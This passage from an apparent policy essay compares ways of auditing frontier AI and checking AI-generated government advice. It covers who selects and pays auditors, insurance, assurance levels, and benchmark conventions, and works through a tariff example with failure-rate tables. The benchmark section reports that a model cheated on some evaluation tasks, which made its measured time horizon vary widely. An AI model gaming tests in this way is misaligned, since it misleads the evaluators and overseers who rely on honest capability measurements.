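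| Law or proposal | Who approves the auditor? | Who chooses it? | Who pays it? | Who re-checks its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California law) | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may, at market rates | The agency can drop an IVO, but no routine re-checks |
| AB 1405 (California law) | The same agency registers auditors | The client | The client may | The agency can investigate complaints |
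| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Large developers retain one | Presumably the developer | CAISI reviews the results |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under secretary of commerce | The largest developers retain one | Not specified, presumably the developer | The under secretary can order another assessment |

The FRONTIER Act has stricter payment rules for a separate yearly audit, which checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and has a lower size threshold. Payment for that audit can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such clause, although the under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest.

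The under secretary can order another assessment, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the closest any of these texts comes to Gujarat's repeated pollution readings. The wording seems to let the under secretary use an IVO that the developer did not choose, but it doesn't require this or require any share of the assessments to be repeated.

### Would developers hire their own referees?

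The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them. The full version of its essay, in AI Frontiers, compares IVOs with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when competition for business pressured the agencies to be lenient. Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative as Fitch grew, which supports this worry.

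An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit. But the companies do pay their auditors, and the audits are more trustworthy partly because a federal board inspects the audit firms. The comparison is therefore a better argument for supervising IVOs closely than for letting developers choose them.

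Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its license if a model it verified turned out not to have been safe enough, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This is a substantial penalty for leniency and a good rule, but it may rarely apply. If leniency led to a visible failure in one year out of 100, a lenient IVO would have about a 90 percent chance of collecting fees for a decade without one. The act would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

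The section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from interviewing several IVOs and hiring the most lenient, or from replacing one that was too strict. The under secretary's rules could address this. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry and how competitive the market was. Independence and competition may conflict, because an IVO with many competitors has more reason to fear losing a client.

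Supporters of IVOs accept part of the objection. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be a single IVO or a competitive market. Fathom thinks competition suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk. Yet in July it welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which makes those checks mandatory, as a bill to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

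AI companies have proposed different solutions. As Fathom describes it, Anthropic's plan includes licensing, pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. OpenAI's plan would let developers retain their own auditors without requiring a government license. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest. Pooled funding is probably the most useful of these ideas, because an independent verification organization (IVO) funded from a common pool risks less income by annoying one developer. Pooled funding would work best if developers also had no say in which IVO they got.

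### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law and AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose an insurer thinks an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of claims is then $10 million a year. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the insurer can offer the developer a discount of up to $5 million for adopting it. An insurer that overlooks the risk will eventually have to pay the claims, while an IVO that overlooks it would mainly risk its license.

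Insurers may also support safety work that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors. An insurer that covers the whole street has reason to count that benefit, but the owner has little.

To set a premium, though, an insurer has to know how risky a system is. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is more hopeful, reporting that some small AI companies already buy insurance to win business customers and have to adopt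 the safeguards their insurers require. But it agrees that insurers still lack good models of the risks from the most advanced systems.

Insurers may therefore need something like IVOs to supply the information. An insurer would at least be a better client than the developer, because it would lose money if the audit were too lenient. That incentive stops at the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion.

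Liability insurance would do even less for government advice. It pays when somebody has a legal claim, and a government that collects $10 billion less than an AI system predicted will usually have nobody to sue. A contract could make the AI company responsible for such errors, but few companies would accept a risk of that size.

### How much does the auditor get to see?

Independent auditors can still be wrong if they only see what the company shows them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

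- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more access to non-public information and depends less on the company's own statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, including systems it uses only internally.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would take still fewer of the company's claims on trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

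Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. This could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computers, minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize documents that were too sensitive to share.

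Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally possible, so even an honest auditor can't currently rule out that a company has hidden something important.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees financial auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. AVERI, the non-profit that led the work, has interests of its own. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute,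 calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change. A government office that relied on an audited system would need to know whether the system had changed since the audit.

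### Different scores for the same model

AI evaluators must choose conventions, much as budget estimators choose a baseline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the tasks on which the model cheated.

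The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Treating a cheated task as a failure lowers the time horizon, and treating it as a success raises it. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should prefer the first approach. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might learn more from the second. (METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are rough in any case.)

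ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzles that people can solve without instructions, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task. ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare companies' models. The higher score may be the better guide to what a customer using OpenAI's software would get.

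Fathom cites guidance from OpenAI that makes a similar point. A model's performance also depends on its tools, memory and budget, so testing the model alone is like crash-testing an engine instead of a car. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about any fact. If the limit for a certain kind of release were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be either well below or far above it.

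The FRONTIER Act leaves much room for such differences because each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, although the under secretary would set minimum requirements. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable would also be partly a value judgment, because the act defines a developer's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could agree that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether its medical uses justified that risk.

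Fathom wants the government to set the required safety outcomes rather than only the audit method. Fathom is right that an audit method alone doesn't establish what counts as safe enough. But the government would probably have to set some measurement rules too, because required outcomes don't specify how to count cheating or which software to test with. Otherwise, developers could choose the measurement rules that favor them.

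### Three designs for checking a tariff schedule

Suppose a trade office asks an AI system to design a new tariff schedule. By law, the schedule can take effect only if it will raise at least $35 billion a year. The system proposes tariffs on several thousand kinds of goods and projects that they will raise $40 billion. Its developer has passed every safety audit, and the system does well on tests of economics.

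The answer is right in one sense, because the tariffs would bring in $40 billion of customs duties. But the government would lose a quarter of that in other taxes, leaving a net gain of $30 billion. If the law means net revenue, the schedule should fail.

The government could check the schedule in at least three ways:

- **A single certifier.** One public body makes its own estimate and decides whether the schedule passes.
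- **Certifiers that the office chooses.** The government licenses five certifiers, and the schedule passes if the one the office picks approves it.
- **One verdict with outside checkers.** One public body sets the conventions in advance and issues the binding verdict. It also assigns two outside checkers, who make their own estimates and publish them.

The second design has the most obvious problem with conventions. If the law doesn't specify net revenue, the office can pick a certifier that counts only customs duties, and the schedule can then pass without anyone lying or making a mistake.

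Estimation errors matter even if everyone uses net revenue. Suppose honest estimates follow a bell curve with a typical error of $5 billion. In the second column of the table, the errors are independent. In the third, everyone took the same wrong figure from the same study and subtracts only 5 percent for lost taxes, so the estimates center on $38 billion instead of $30 billion. In the third design, the body uses the median of the three estimates.

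| Design | Chance of wrongly passing, independent errors | Chance of wrongly passing, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Single certifier | 16% | 73% |
| Office picks the most favorable of five | 58% | over 99% |
| Middle of the body's estimate and two checkers' | 7% | 82% |

When errors are independent, outside checkers cut the risk by more than half, while letting the office choose makes it more than three times as high. If the estimators share a mistake, the risk is slightly higher with outside checkers than with a single certifier, because the checkers reduce the random errors that would sometimes have pushed an estimate below $35 billion.

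Even if one checker uses tax records and estimates the lost taxes correctly, using the middle estimate would still wrongly pass the schedule 59 percent of the time, because the other two would usually outvote that checker. The body would do much better to ask why one estimate was about $8 billion lower than the others. Outside checkers are most useful when they have different data and the body has to answer their objections. If all three asked similar AI models, the third column would probably be the better guide.

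### Capture, cost, speed and responsibility

A single certifier is an obvious target for political pressure, since a government that controls its budget and appointments has only one body to influence. Letting the office choose among several certifiers doesn't solve this, because instead of pressuring one certifier it can switch to another, much as committee chairs could under H.R. 2524.

The third design still leaves one powerful body, and whoever sets its conventions can decide the result without changing the estimates. The Senate's choice of a current-policy baseline in 2025 had this effect. To make such a change harder to hide, the body could fix its conventions before it sees a proposal and publish the result under the old convention whenever it adopts a new one. The checkers should also be free to publish results under other conventions, as long as they include the result under the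 official one.

The body might also assign friendly checkers to difficult cases. Random assignment from an approved list would prevent this. A common fund could pay checkers a fixed fee, as in the Gujarat experiment, and part of the fee could depend on accuracy. An accuracy bonus would suit tariff estimates because customs revenue arrives every month, although nobody can directly observe how much revenue from other taxes is lost. The bonus would come far too late for advice about the economy in 2054.

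A single certifier is the cheapest design. If a full estimate costs $200,000, the third design costs at least $600,000, plus the cost of keeping the checkers' models and data up to date. That is little compared with a $10 billion error in revenue, but too much for a question about a local library's hours. The government could use outside checkers for all large decisions and a random sample of small ones. The second design can cost the government less than a single certifier if the office or an AI company pays. But if certifiers offer free preliminary opinions to win business, the office can ask all five at no cost.

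Speed may be the hardest problem for the third design. An AI system can redesign the schedule in minutes, while human estimators may need weeks to check it. If the office changes a few tariffs after each objection, the checkers could spend months on versions that nobody intends to use. The body could require the office to submit a final version, and could then give the checkers a deadline, such as three weeks. In an emergency, it could issue a provisional verdict first. For tariffs, that would be a last resort, because refunding illegal tariffs in 2026 was slow and led to court cases.

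The second design would be the fastest if certifiers competed on speed, but they might save time by skipping work, as many auditors in Gujarat did under the old system.

Responsibility is clearest with a single certifier, because everyone knows who approved the schedule. In the second design, the office can say it relied on a licensed expert, the expert can say it relied on the office's information, and the government can say it only issued the license.

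The third design can keep responsibility almost as clear if the checkers have no vote. The public body would sign the verdict and publish a reply to each checker's main objection. If the tariffs later raised $30 billion, anyone could see whether a checker had warned about the lost taxes and why the body had disagreed. With a single certifier, people would know whom to blame but might never learn that anyone could have caught the mistake.
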